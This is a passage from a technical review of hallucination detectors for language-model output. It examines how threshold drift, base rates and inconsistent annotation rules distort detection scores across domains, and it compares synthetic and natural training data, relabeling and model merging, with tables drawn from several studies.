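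Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to how closely the summaries copy the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries reuse much of the article's wording, so correct ones score high, and even a small departure from the source can indicate an error. XSum summaries reword and condense more, so they are harder to verify, and even correct ones score lower.

Suppose a detector gives correct summaries a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7 on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.5 and 0.3 on XSum. It ranks the summaries perfectly within each dataset, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.8 works for CNN/DailyMail but flags every XSum summary. Lowering it to 0.4 fixes the XSum results but passes every CNN/DailyMail summary. At 0.6, the detector passes every CNN/DailyMail summary and flags every XSum summary.

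Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, provide more direct evidence that copying affects the scores. They tested five detectors on 14 sets of claims, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily reworded. A new threshold can correct for less copying across a whole dataset, but not for a mix of unsupported claims that copy the source's wording and supported claims that reword it.

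At a fixed threshold, the balance between misses and false alarms varied widely across datasets. For both Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, the share of supported claims accepted differed from the share of unsupported claims caught by more than 20 percentage points on seven of the 14 datasets. On one of them, ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates but the same balanced accuracy.

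A detector's threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector still ranks examples well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested activation probes that detect compliance, not hallucination, in 20 domains. Moving a probe to a new domain lowered its average AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of transfers. The median was 7%, so a developer who checked only one or two new domains could easily miss the problem.

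### When errors become rarer

A detector's precision depends on the base rate π, the share of texts that contain an error:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 is run on 1,000 texts. If half of them contain an error, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so its precision is 0.89. If only 5% contain one, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so its precision is 0.30. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.43, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. AUROC doesn't change either, as long as the hallucinated and clean texts each look the same as before.

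A stricter threshold helps, but to get back to a precision of 0.89 with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%, which is 19 times lower. Raising the threshold that far would usually make it miss many more errors. The Bayes correction for a new base rate has the same limit, and the probabilities it relies on may be wrong on new data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 0.023 to 0.156 in new domains.

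*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how strongly base rates can affect a transfer test. Four small language models each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 200 answers per dataset. An automatic comparison with reference answers labeled 93% of the "scientific" answers as hallucinated, 74% of the open-domain ones and 2.5% of the "commonsense" ones. For each of six detection methods, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others.

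The table gives the average F1. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

| Threshold chosen on | Tested on commonsense | Tested on open-domain | Tested on scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif concludes that class frequency is the main factor in transfer between domains. The last row supports this, because thresholds from the two datasets with many errors did about as well as flagging everything, or worse. Even the threshold chosen on the scientific answers scored only 0.85 on them, while flagging all of them would have scored 0.96, so the threshold search seems not to have included that option.

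The commonsense set contains only five hallucinations, all from the same model, so catching or missing one changes recall by 20 points. The set's low hallucination rate is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6% if the answers are treated as independent, but five examples are too few to show how well any method detects commonsense errors. Cherif reports an AUROC of 0.932 for one method, which depends entirely on how the method ranked those five answers against the rest.

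The names of the domains are also misleading. The "scientific" questions come from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The "commonsense" questions are multiple-choice school science questions. The gap between 93% and 2.5% therefore reflects the difficulty and format of the questions at least as much as their subject. Because F1 depends so strongly on the base rate, the table can't show whether the scores drifted or the rankings got worse.

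### When annotators follow different rules

AggreFact had 100 summaries with conflicting labels, and 98 of them appeared in both the dataset by Maynez and colleagues and FRANK (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*). Tang and colleagues settled these cases using their own judgment.

FRANK has 1,000 XSum summaries. If all of them are also in the other dataset, as Tang and colleagues' description suggests, the two sets of labels differ on about 10%. A small difference is expected because most of these summaries are labelled as wrong in both datasets. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of them, and two sets of labels that each marked a random 92% as wrong would differ on only about 15%. Agreement is much lower on which summaries are correct.

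Both datasets count information from outside the article as an error, so a difference in the written rules can't easily explain the conflicts. But the annotation procedures differ. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators mark spans, while Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each sentence and took the majority view. Some of the conflicts are probably labeling mistakes.

Other disagreements come from the rules themselves, and true but unsupported additions are the most common source. RAGTruth counts them as hallucinations, and FaithBench calls them "benign" if a reader would accept them. Ding and colleagues give them a separate category, "out-dependent", with a formal definition. Sentence s belongs there if

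D ⊭ s, but (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

where D is the document, E is outside knowledge, and ⊨ means "implies". The document alone doesn't establish the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do.

Harmless inferences are harder to separate from additions. A FaithBench article about the Booker Prize says the prize is in its 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators all accepted the summary, but Ding and colleagues labeled it out-dependent because a reader has to know when the 46th prize was awarded. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which a statement mentions the "Red Devils" and the article mentions only "United". Both names refer to Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't know that could reasonably mark an error. Rounding also causes disputes, for example when a document gives 1000.3 and the claim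 says 1000.

Omissions may or may not be labeled as factual errors, depending on the dataset. Tang and colleagues stopped counting them as factual errors in Polytope, along with the dataset's "addition" and "duplication" categories, but kept its separate category for extrinsic inaccuracies.

Annotators who agree that a passage is wrong may still mark different words. Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the majority view of the others. Character F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 0.653, but F1 for exactly matching spans was only 0.288. A tagger that marked errors as well as a typical annotator would therefore score poorly on exact matches.

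A detector that receives only the source and the text gives the same output whichever labeling rule is used, so when two rules conflict, it is wrong under one of them. In Ding and colleagues' data, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful and another 9% were out-dependent. A detector that perfectly followed a lenient rule, flagging only the 15%, would have a recall of 63% (15/24) and a balanced accuracy of 81% under a strict rule that counts both. A detector that perfectly followed the strict rule would have a precision of 63% under the lenient one.

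Telling the detector which rule applies, for example in a language model's instructions, has worked only partly so far. Ding and colleagues gave several models the definitions of all their categories, but the models still classified most out-dependent sentences as faithful. Answering "can't tell" doesn't help on a benchmark with only two labels. *CAAFC* (2026), whose fact-checking system can answer "unverifiable", points out that such benchmarks in effect penalize that answer.

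### Finding the cause

To diagnose a failure, a developer can draw a random sample of the new data and have people label it under one written rule. The developer can then calculate the AUROC, along with the recall and false positive rate at the old threshold, and compare all three with their values on the old data.

| What happens on the new data | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, recall and false positive rate hold, but precision and F1 change | Different base rate | Choose a threshold for the new rate |
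| AUROC holds, but recall and false positive rate both rise or both fall | Scores have drifted | Reset the threshold |
| AUROC falls, then recovers once both datasets have labels under one rule | Different labeling rule | Keep the new labels, and retrain if the detector learned another rule |
| AUROC falls and stays low under one rule | Worse ranking | Retrain on suitable examples |

Several causes can occur together, so the table is a starting point. F1 alone can't distinguish between them, and AUROC can mislead when it pools different kinds of text, as it did for ReDeEP on RAGTruth. Pooling can also make correlations misleading. Pagnoni and colleagues found that FEQA's scores seemed clearly related to human judgments when summaries from all systems and datasets were pooled, but had almost no relation to them within any single system and dataset.

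When errors are rare, measuring recall requires labeling many texts. If 5% of texts contain an error, 200 labeled texts will include about ten. A detector that catches eight of them has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If half of the 200 texts contained an error, the interval for the same estimated recall would be roughly 71% to 87%. Precision takes less labeling to measure because people need to check only the flagged texts, but checking those provides no information about the errors the detector missed.

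### What a new threshold can repair

Godbole and Jia tested three ways to use a small labeled sample. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, adjusted it using labeled claims from one generator, and then estimated how often the other five generators made unsupported claims. The first method chooses the threshold that makes the share of flagged claims match the true error rate in the sample. The second chooses the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. The third keeps the old threshold and corrects the count of flags:

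estimated error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the earlier example with 5% errors, the detector flags 13.5% of all texts. The formula gives (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

The table shows how far the estimates were from the true error rates, in percentage points, averaged over generators.

| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Threshold matched to error rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy | Corrected count |
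|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the error rate worked on all four parts. Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse, probably because that metric gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones, so a threshold can score well despite many false alarms. The corrected count helped only on answers. It requires good estimates of recall and the false positive rate, which a sample with few errors can't provide. When the sample came from GPT-3.5, the generator with the fewest errors, the corrected count was off by an average of 65.6 points on CNN/DailyMail.

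Even the best method in this test, a matched threshold, can estimate the error rate correctly while mislabeling many claims. For example, if a detector misses 50 errors and wrongly flags 50 clean claims, the mistakes cancel out and its estimate is exactly right. A matched threshold is therefore useful for comparing generators, but users who act on individual flags still need a detector that ranks errors above clean claims.

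A threshold chosen on a small sample from one dataset can also be worse than one chosen on a larger sample from several. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval scored 61.6% when Tang and colleagues chose a threshold for each dataset, but 67.8% when they used one threshold for all of them. SummaC-Conv's score fell from 70.3% to 61.0% with the single threshold. The two sets of figures combine the datasets differently, so not all of the change comes from the thresholds.

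### What new labels can repair

Seo and colleagues show how to relabel data without having people reread every example. Four language models checked 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. If a model disagreed with the original label, three more checks assessed its reasoning. People then inspected the 344 examples that remained and judged 117 to be mislabeled (6.7% of the total) and 159 to be ambiguous (9.1%).

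Correcting the first group and removing the second changed the ranking of detectors. Before these changes, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked second of nine, with an average F1 over the two labels of 73.4%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7%. Afterwards, o1 ranked second with 85.4% and MiniCheck ranked fifth with 81.2%.

Part of that change may come from the procedure, because people inspected only examples where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the label. Errors that all four models shared with the original annotators therefore stayed in. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 may judge texts much as those models do, which would give it an advantage over MiniCheck. The same selection probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4%, far below chance, on the ambiguous examples, which were chosen because models like o1 had rejected their labels.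 Seo and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the benchmarks treat such cases differently.

Relabeling can't settle every case. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the inspected examples in the first round. Relabeling also doesn't change the detector, which will keep flagging true additions if its training data counted them as errors.

Correcting a dataset's labels can change its base rate. Seo and colleagues sampled AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries so that half were labeled unsupported, but after the corrections only about a quarter were. Developers should therefore finalize the labels before setting the threshold.

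## Making training errors more realistic

When a detector ranks texts badly on new data, the developer has to retrain it, and the errors in its training data should resemble those it will need to catch. Because natural errors are expensive to label, researchers have tried making artificial errors subtler, or letting models make their own errors and having another model label them.

### One claim, several documents

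*MiniCheck* describes a method that keeps the claim fixed and changes the document. It starts from a claim that a person wrote, such as "The museum opened in 1987 and stands on the site of a former brewery."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, the opening year and the former brewery.
2. GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact that support it only together. For the year, they could be "The museum opened two years after the railway station" and "The station opened in 1985." For the brewery, they could be "The museum stands on land that the Harlow company sold" and "Until the sale, Harlow ran a brewery there."
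3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from only three of the sentences. If the station's opening year is missing, a reader can't work out when the museum opened. GPT-4 checks that the fact no longer follows from what is left, and the program discards the document if it does.
5. The program makes shorter claims from some of the facts and pairs them with the same documents.

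The table shows the labels for three of the five possible documents.

| Document | "Opened in 1987" | "On the site of a former brewery" | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the station's opening year | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the sentence about Harlow's brewery | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The same claim occurs with both labels, so a detector can't infer the label from the claim's wording, as it can when a swapped word leaves traces. Each shortened document also occurs with both labels. To predict every label correctly, a detector has to compare the claim with the document and combine information across sentences.

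The pairing still leaves a clue, because a claim with more facts is more likely to include an unsupported one. If the program kept all 15 combinations of five documents and three claims, the whole two-fact claim would be supported by one of the five documents and each single-fact claim by three. A detector could then label ten of the 15 correctly just by calling the two-fact claim unsupported and the single-fact claims supported every time.

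In this first method, GPT-4 writes all the documents, so they may not resemble what a detector reads in practice. A second method starts from documents that people wrote. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the program deletes each sentence of the passage in turn. GPT-4 then judges which facts in the summary each shortened passage still supports. The program also pairs the summary with other parts of the same document, which may support some of the summary's facts in different words.

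### Training on 14,000 synthetic examples

Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to be difficult for entailment classifiers. They trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on this mixture.

They also built LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten human-labeled datasets, including news and meeting summaries, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia claims with their cited sources. None of its errors were inserted on purpose, and the detectors had not trained on it. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent, first with a threshold of 0.5 and then with a threshold chosen for each dataset. AlignScore is an older detector trained on 4.7 million examples.

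| Detector | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| AlignScore with more training on the 14,000 synthetic examples | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Flan-T5, ANLI examples only | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| Flan-T5, ANLI and synthetic examples (MiniCheck) | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 75.3 | – |

MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic examples, nearly matched GPT-4. This is good evidence that such training can help a detector find natural errors. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

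Without the synthetic examples, the score fell by 14.8 points at the fixed threshold of 0.5 but by only 6.0 with tuned thresholds. More than half of the benefit therefore came from making the detector's outputs suit that fixed threshold on all the datasets. This helps developers who have no labeled data, but those who can tune a threshold should expect a smaller gain. The benefits of the two kinds of synthetic data also overlapped, since removing just one kind lowered the score by only 2.0 or 3.2 points.

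Another experiment in *MiniCheck* suggests that how the training examples are made matters. The researchers made 7,000 simpler examples by asking GPT-4 to write summary sentences and then insert errors into them. A detector trained on these did worse than chance on held-out examples from the first method, which writes a document for each claim. Detectors trained on examples from either of the full methods did better on the other method's examples than all the older detectors tested. However, the researchers designed both sets to require combining sentences, so the comparison favors their own data.

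Three of the researchers checked the automatic labels for 40 examples from each method, agreeing on the right labels after discussion. The automatic labels were correct for 80% of the first set and 78% of the second, while the researchers averaged 85% and 88% when working alone. With samples this small, the true accuracy of the automatic labels could be between about 65% and 90%. Some of the disagreements were matters of judgment. For example, one claim was that a couple married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the document only placed them there after the wedding.

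MiniCheck's scores also varied widely between datasets. It scored 86.2% on REVEAL, which checks reasoning steps against Wikipedia, but only 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA, so the weakness isn't limited to models trained on synthetic data.

### MiniCheck on the public leaderboard

LLM-AggreFact is now a public leaderboard, with RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The company Bespoke Labs trained this larger version of MiniCheck on examples written by Llama-3.1-405B. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4%, which isn't directly comparable to the original MiniCheck's 74.7% because the earlier score doesn't include RAGTruth.

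That first place dates from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the list has changed since. IBM reported that its Granite Guardian detectors were in the top three on October 2, 2025. Bespoke Labs attributes many of the 7-billion-parameter model's gains to careful selection of training data, not only to its size. That data is private, so outside researchers can't easily test this claim.

### Errors that follow a pattern and match the style

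MiniCheck's unsupported claims are fluent, but they weren't designed to resemble a particular product's mistakes. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) let a developer specify which errors to produce. They started with 1,000 correct replies from each of three sets of conversations, mostly about films, books and music.

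For each correct reply, a language model receives a description and one example of an error pattern, then writes three wrong replies that follow the pattern. The same model rates the three from 1 to 10 for how hallucinated and how plausible they are, and the program keeps the best one. Repeating this for three patterns gives 3,000 hallucinated replies for every 1,000 correct ones.

The model also gets a list of style rules, so that a detector can't recognize wrong replies by their length or tone. Another language model writes the list by describing the style of the correct replies in batches and then merging its descriptions. The rules for one dataset include keeping replies short and using contractions and polite phrases.

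A small text classifier trained on these examples had an average F1 of 0.938, but the same language model had written the errors in both the training and test data. Xie and colleagues then tested the classifier on errors written by other language models, and on conversations from the other two datasets. The table gives the average F1. The last row is calculated from the share of hallucinated replies, assuming that F1 measures how well the detector finds hallucinations.

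| Training data | Errors by unseen models | Unseen conversation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One model's errors, full method | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Several models' errors, full method | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| Same method without style rules | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| HaluEval's method | 0.760 | 0.807 |
| None (flag every reply) | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Three quarters of the replies are hallucinated, so flagging every reply gives an F1 score of 0.857. The detector trained on one model's errors scored slightly lower than that on errors by models it hadn't seen. Xie and colleagues describe its generalization as strong, mainly because it beat prompted language models by a wide margin, but those models averaged only 0.613, far below the score for flagging every reply.

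The style rules helped on unseen datasets but not on errors by unseen models. They moved the wrong replies only 7% to 12% closer to the correct ones on average, by three measures of distance between sets of texts. In two of the datasets, people wrote the correct replies and language models wrote all the wrong ones, so the detector could still have learned to recognize machine-written text.

All the test errors were synthetic, so these scores don't show how well the detector finds natural errors. Two of the three error patterns, irrelevant content and nonsensical replies, also don't require a false statement. In the researchers' example, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The correct reply names the singer and the year and admits to not knowing the meaning. The wrong-entity version replaces the singer, Chris Brown, with the basketball player LeBron James. The irrelevant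 version explains that "3x" means three times in mathematics. The nonsensical version gives the right singer and year but leaves out the admission. A detector trained on such examples learns partly to flag unhelpful replies.

The wrong-entity pattern is the closest to an ordinary hallucination, and it was the hardest to detect after training on only the other two patterns. When Xie and colleagues left it out of the training data, F1 on wrong entities fell from 0.858 to 0.451 on one dataset, and by 0.13 and 0.18 on the others. Leaving out either of the other patterns had little effect. A detector may therefore miss an important kind of error if its developer forgets to list it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that hand-picked patterns may not cover every hallucination, and that different kinds of real errors won't be equally common.

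### Labeling what models write unprompted

Another approach is to label the mistakes models make on ordinary tasks. *TrueTeacher* (2023) applies this to summaries. Several models summarize documents without being told to make errors, and a large language model, the teacher, labels each summary as consistent with its document or not. The researchers generated 1.4 million examples this way and used them to train a smaller detector, the student.

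Both the errors and the correct text are natural. Training the detector doesn't require human-written summaries as examples of correct text, which avoids the wrong labels that Goyal and Durrett's method inherited from XSum. The data also reflects how often the summarizers make each kind of mistake.

If the teacher that labels the training data regularly accepts a subtle error, the student learns to accept it too. Random mistakes do less harm, because they partly cancel out over many examples. That may be why the student did better than its teacher on TRUE, a collection of datasets for checking whether text is consistent with its source.

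Natural errors can also be too narrow, because they come from the summarizers of one period. *TrueTeacher* reports that its data made the student more robust to new domains than older synthetic data did. But in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, the student's balanced accuracy was 16 points lower on RAGTruth's language-model summaries than on AggreFact's newest summaries. Part of that loss may come from length, because the detectors scored whole summaries at once. The MiniCheck detector checked TofuEval's language-model summaries one sentence at a time and showed no such loss. It scored 74% and 77% on TofuEval's two parts, compared with 70% and 74% on AggreFact's.

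### Provoking errors by withholding the source

If a model rarely makes mistakes, labeling its ordinary output gives few examples of hallucination. PsiloQA avoids this problem by withholding the passage that contains the answer, and about four in five of the resulting answers contain an error.

GPT-4o had the passage and the right answer when it marked the errors, which made the task easier than judging an answer from memory. To check these marks, Rykov and colleagues had three people mark 100 English answers. Two people's marks overlapped by 77% on average, measured as the characters both had marked divided by those either had marked. GPT-4o's marks overlapped by 71% with the three people's combined marks. The English labels therefore seem fairly close to human quality, but this check didn't cover the other 13 languages.

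Labeling all of PsiloQA cost about $535, or less than a cent per answer, which is low enough to make a large dataset possible. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's roughly 6,000 answers cost around $3,000, or about 50 cents each.

A multilingual tagger had higher average precision on three other datasets when trained on PsiloQA's English answers than when trained on RAGTruth's answers. With PsiloQA, average precision was 70% instead of 46% on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual set of model answers. It was 56% instead of 41% on HalluEntity, a set of biographies by ChatGPT, and 23% instead of 19% on FAVA-Bench, which covers several types of error. PsiloQA had a large advantage in the overlap between predicted and marked spans only on Mu-SHROOM.

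This doesn't show that provoked errors are better training data than the errors in RAGTruth. PsiloQA has more than four times as many English training examples, as Rykov and colleagues point out. Its answers also came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so on that test the detector was checking text from generators it had seen in training.

PsiloQA is also limited to answers to questions, and about half of them concern geography or sports. The program removed refusals, so a detector trained on the dataset has none to learn from. More importantly, PsiloQA lacks errors in which a model misreads a source, as when Llama-2-13B mixed two hurricane forecasts.

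### FaithLens and better use of existing errors

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, improved a detector without creating any new errors to train it on. They combined the ANLI examples and both kinds of synthetic data from MiniCheck with about 17,000 examples from an earlier detector, FactCG. FactCG's claims require several steps of reasoning, and their labels don't depend on a language model's judgment.

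What they synthesized was explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from China, read each of the 35,554 examples from ANLI and MiniCheck and wrote its reasoning, a short explanation and a label. Three filters then removed about two thirds of the examples:

- The first removed 14,258 examples for which DeepSeek's label differed from the original one.
- The second removed 4,363 whose explanation didn't make Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were about to train, more confident in the right label.
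- The third removed 5,004 that were of little use for other kinds of example. The researchers picked ten varied examples and kept a new one only if showing it to Llama helped with at least half of them.

The first filter rejected 40% of the examples, about twice the error rate found by hand in *MiniCheck*'s synthetic data, so it probably removed many hard examples with correct labels as well as examples with wrong labels. Si and colleagues added the third filter partly because the first could leave too many easy examples.

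They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the remaining 11,929 explanations and labels, then used reinforcement learning on the FactCG examples. For each example, the model writes seven responses, and the training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = R_label + R_explanation + R_format

Each part of the reward is 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the label is right. The second is 1 if an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B gives the right label when it is also given the explanation. The third is 1 if the response has the required format. In the museum example, "the document never gives the station's opening year" would help the untrained copy label the claim as unsupported. But an explanation that only stated the label could earn the same reward.

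Si and colleagues tested the detector on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, whose claims require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. They used the versions with Seo and colleagues' corrected labels. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the two labels, for all 12 datasets and for four of them.

| Detector | All 12 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | Meeting summaries | RAGTruth | HoVer |
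|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCG | 78.2 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 80.7 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 82.9 |

None of the 12 datasets is among the training sources, but not every kind of task was new. One of MiniCheck's two methods uses summary sentences, and both FactCG's data and HoVer focus on claims that take several steps to check.

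FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. Si and colleagues' cost figures cover about 1,200 examples from the 12 datasets, and a score near 86% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about two points either way. Running FaithLens on those examples cost 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Its 5.7-point lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is more convincing, but it ranged from 14.9 points on CNN/DailyMail summaries to zero on RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues corrected many of the CNN/DailyMail labels, and these corrections may also favor a detector that learned from a language model's reasoning, because language models selected which labels people rechecked.

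Training Llama-3.1-8B on all 52,268 examples with labels alone gave a score of 79.1%. Adding the explanations, filters and reinforcement learning raised it to 86.4% with the same errors in the data. Without the reinforcement learning, the score was 82.6%, and without the filters it was 81.2%. A developer may therefore be able to improve a detector considerably by choosing examples and training on them differently, before looking for more realistic errors.

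## Training on mixed sources and adapting to a new domain

A developer who can't predict what a detector will have to check can train it on several tasks, generators or subjects. *MiniCheck*'s training data combined three sources, and Xiong and colleagues attribute RAGLens's good transfer to the variety of tasks in RAGTruth. If the detector still fails in a new domain, the developer can adapt it. Adaptation methods range from those that need hundreds of labels from the new domain to those that need no data from it.

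### Adding code and a second generator

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested mixed training on TokenHD, a tagger that marks wrong tokens in solutions to math problems. These solutions have no source document, so a hallucination here is a reasoning mistake, such as a wrong intermediate result.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions in the original training data, and four other language models marked the mistakes. The researchers combined the four sets of marks, giving more weight to models that agreed more closely with stronger models on a small sample. Few tokens are wrong, so training penalizes the detector's errors on them more heavily. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, the penalty for missing one is about 19 times the penalty for flagging a correct one.

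Min and colleagues then added mathematics solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and programs by both generators. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's token-level F1, in percent, on answers that contain an error. Math-500 contains mathematics problems, and Code-Elo and LiveCodeBench-Lite contain programming problems. The last four rows are for weight merging, which the next part explains.

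| Training | Math-500, GPT-4o-mini | Math-500, Gemini | Code-Elo, GPT-4o-mini | Code-Elo, Gemini | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 41.4 | 49.4 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 27.6 |
| Mixed data | 64.6 | 42.5 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 56.8 |
| Merging by averaging | 48.8 | 33.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Merging by task vectors | 41.2 | 32.1 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 48.1 |
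| TIES-Merging | 50.5 | 33.6 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 52.1 |
| DARE-Merging | 49.3 | 32.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 63.4 | 51.9 |

Training on mixed sources recovered most of the F1 lost when the task changed. F1 on GPT-4o-mini's programs rose by 24 and 29 points, with no loss on its mathematics. But F1 on Gemini's mathematics rose by only about 1 point, although the training data now included mathematics by Gemini. The gap between the two generators shrank from 27 points to 5 on Code-Elo, but stayed at about 22 points on Math-500 and 13 on LiveCodeBench-Lite.

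The gap on Math-500 may exist because Gemini's mistakes are harder to find, or because they take up fewer tokens, which lowers F1 by itself. Unfamiliar text probably explains little of the gap. If it were the main cause, training on Gemini's solutions should have helped, unless the mixture contained too few of them. The original tagger also performed well on mathematics written by two other generators it had never seen, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

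Some of the improvement on code may come from flagging more tokens. The mixed tagger wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in GPT-4o-mini's correct Code-Elo programs, up from 1% for the original tagger. Min and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so their figures don't show how much a lower threshold would have helped the original tagger.

The test labels also came from language models, with GPT-5 and o3 labeling mathematics and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeling code. Human reviewers rated the quality of the labels at 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and 4.55 for code. However, the test excluded solutions with a wrong final answer but no marked mistake, so it can't show whether TokenHD finds errors that the labeling models missed entirely.

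### Merging detectors instead of their data

Mixed training has a practical drawback, which is that the developer has to retrain the detector whenever new data arrives. The alternative is to train a separate detector for each source, starting from the same network, and then combine their weights. The simplest method averages them:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the weights of the separate detectors. The task vector method instead adds up how far each detector's weights moved from their starting values θ₀:

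θ = θ₀ + λ × [(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θₙ − θ₀)]

The constant λ controls the size of the combined change. TIES-Merging and DARE-Merging discard some of the changes before combining the rest, to reduce conflicts between detectors.

All four methods scored 1 to 9 points below mixed training on code, but they did much worse on mathematics. F1 on GPT-4o-mini's solutions fell from 64.6% with mixed training to between 41% and 51%. False alarms increased even more. In Gemini's correct mathematics solutions, the mixed tagger wrongly flagged about 3% of tokens, compared with 39% after averaging and 73% after DARE-Merging. The task vector method wrongly flagged the fewest of the four, at 19%, but it also had the lowest F1 on mathematics.

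Merging detectors by averaging their weights can work less well than training one detector on mixed data, probably because different domains require conflicting changes to the weights. If training on mathematics raises a weight by 0.4 and training on code lowers it by 0.4, averaging the two detectors returns that weight to its starting value. Training on both domains together may find weights that work for both. Retraining on the old and new data is therefore the better option for a developer who still has the old data and is able to retrain. A merged detector needs to be tested on the old task before it is used.

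### Forty-one training datasets

TokenHD's mixture covered two tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on many more. A linear probe divides the space of hidden states in two with a boundary called a hyperplane. The researchers wanted to know whether one hyperplane could separate right answers from wrong ones on every kind of task.

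The researchers collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They kept 41 for training and held out the other eight, which made up three whole tasks: answering short questions from memory, summarizing news, and choosing how a sentence or story continues. A hallucination here is a wrong answer. The researchers took wrong answers from multiple-choice options, had OpenAI's models write them, or created them by swapping attributes in descriptions.

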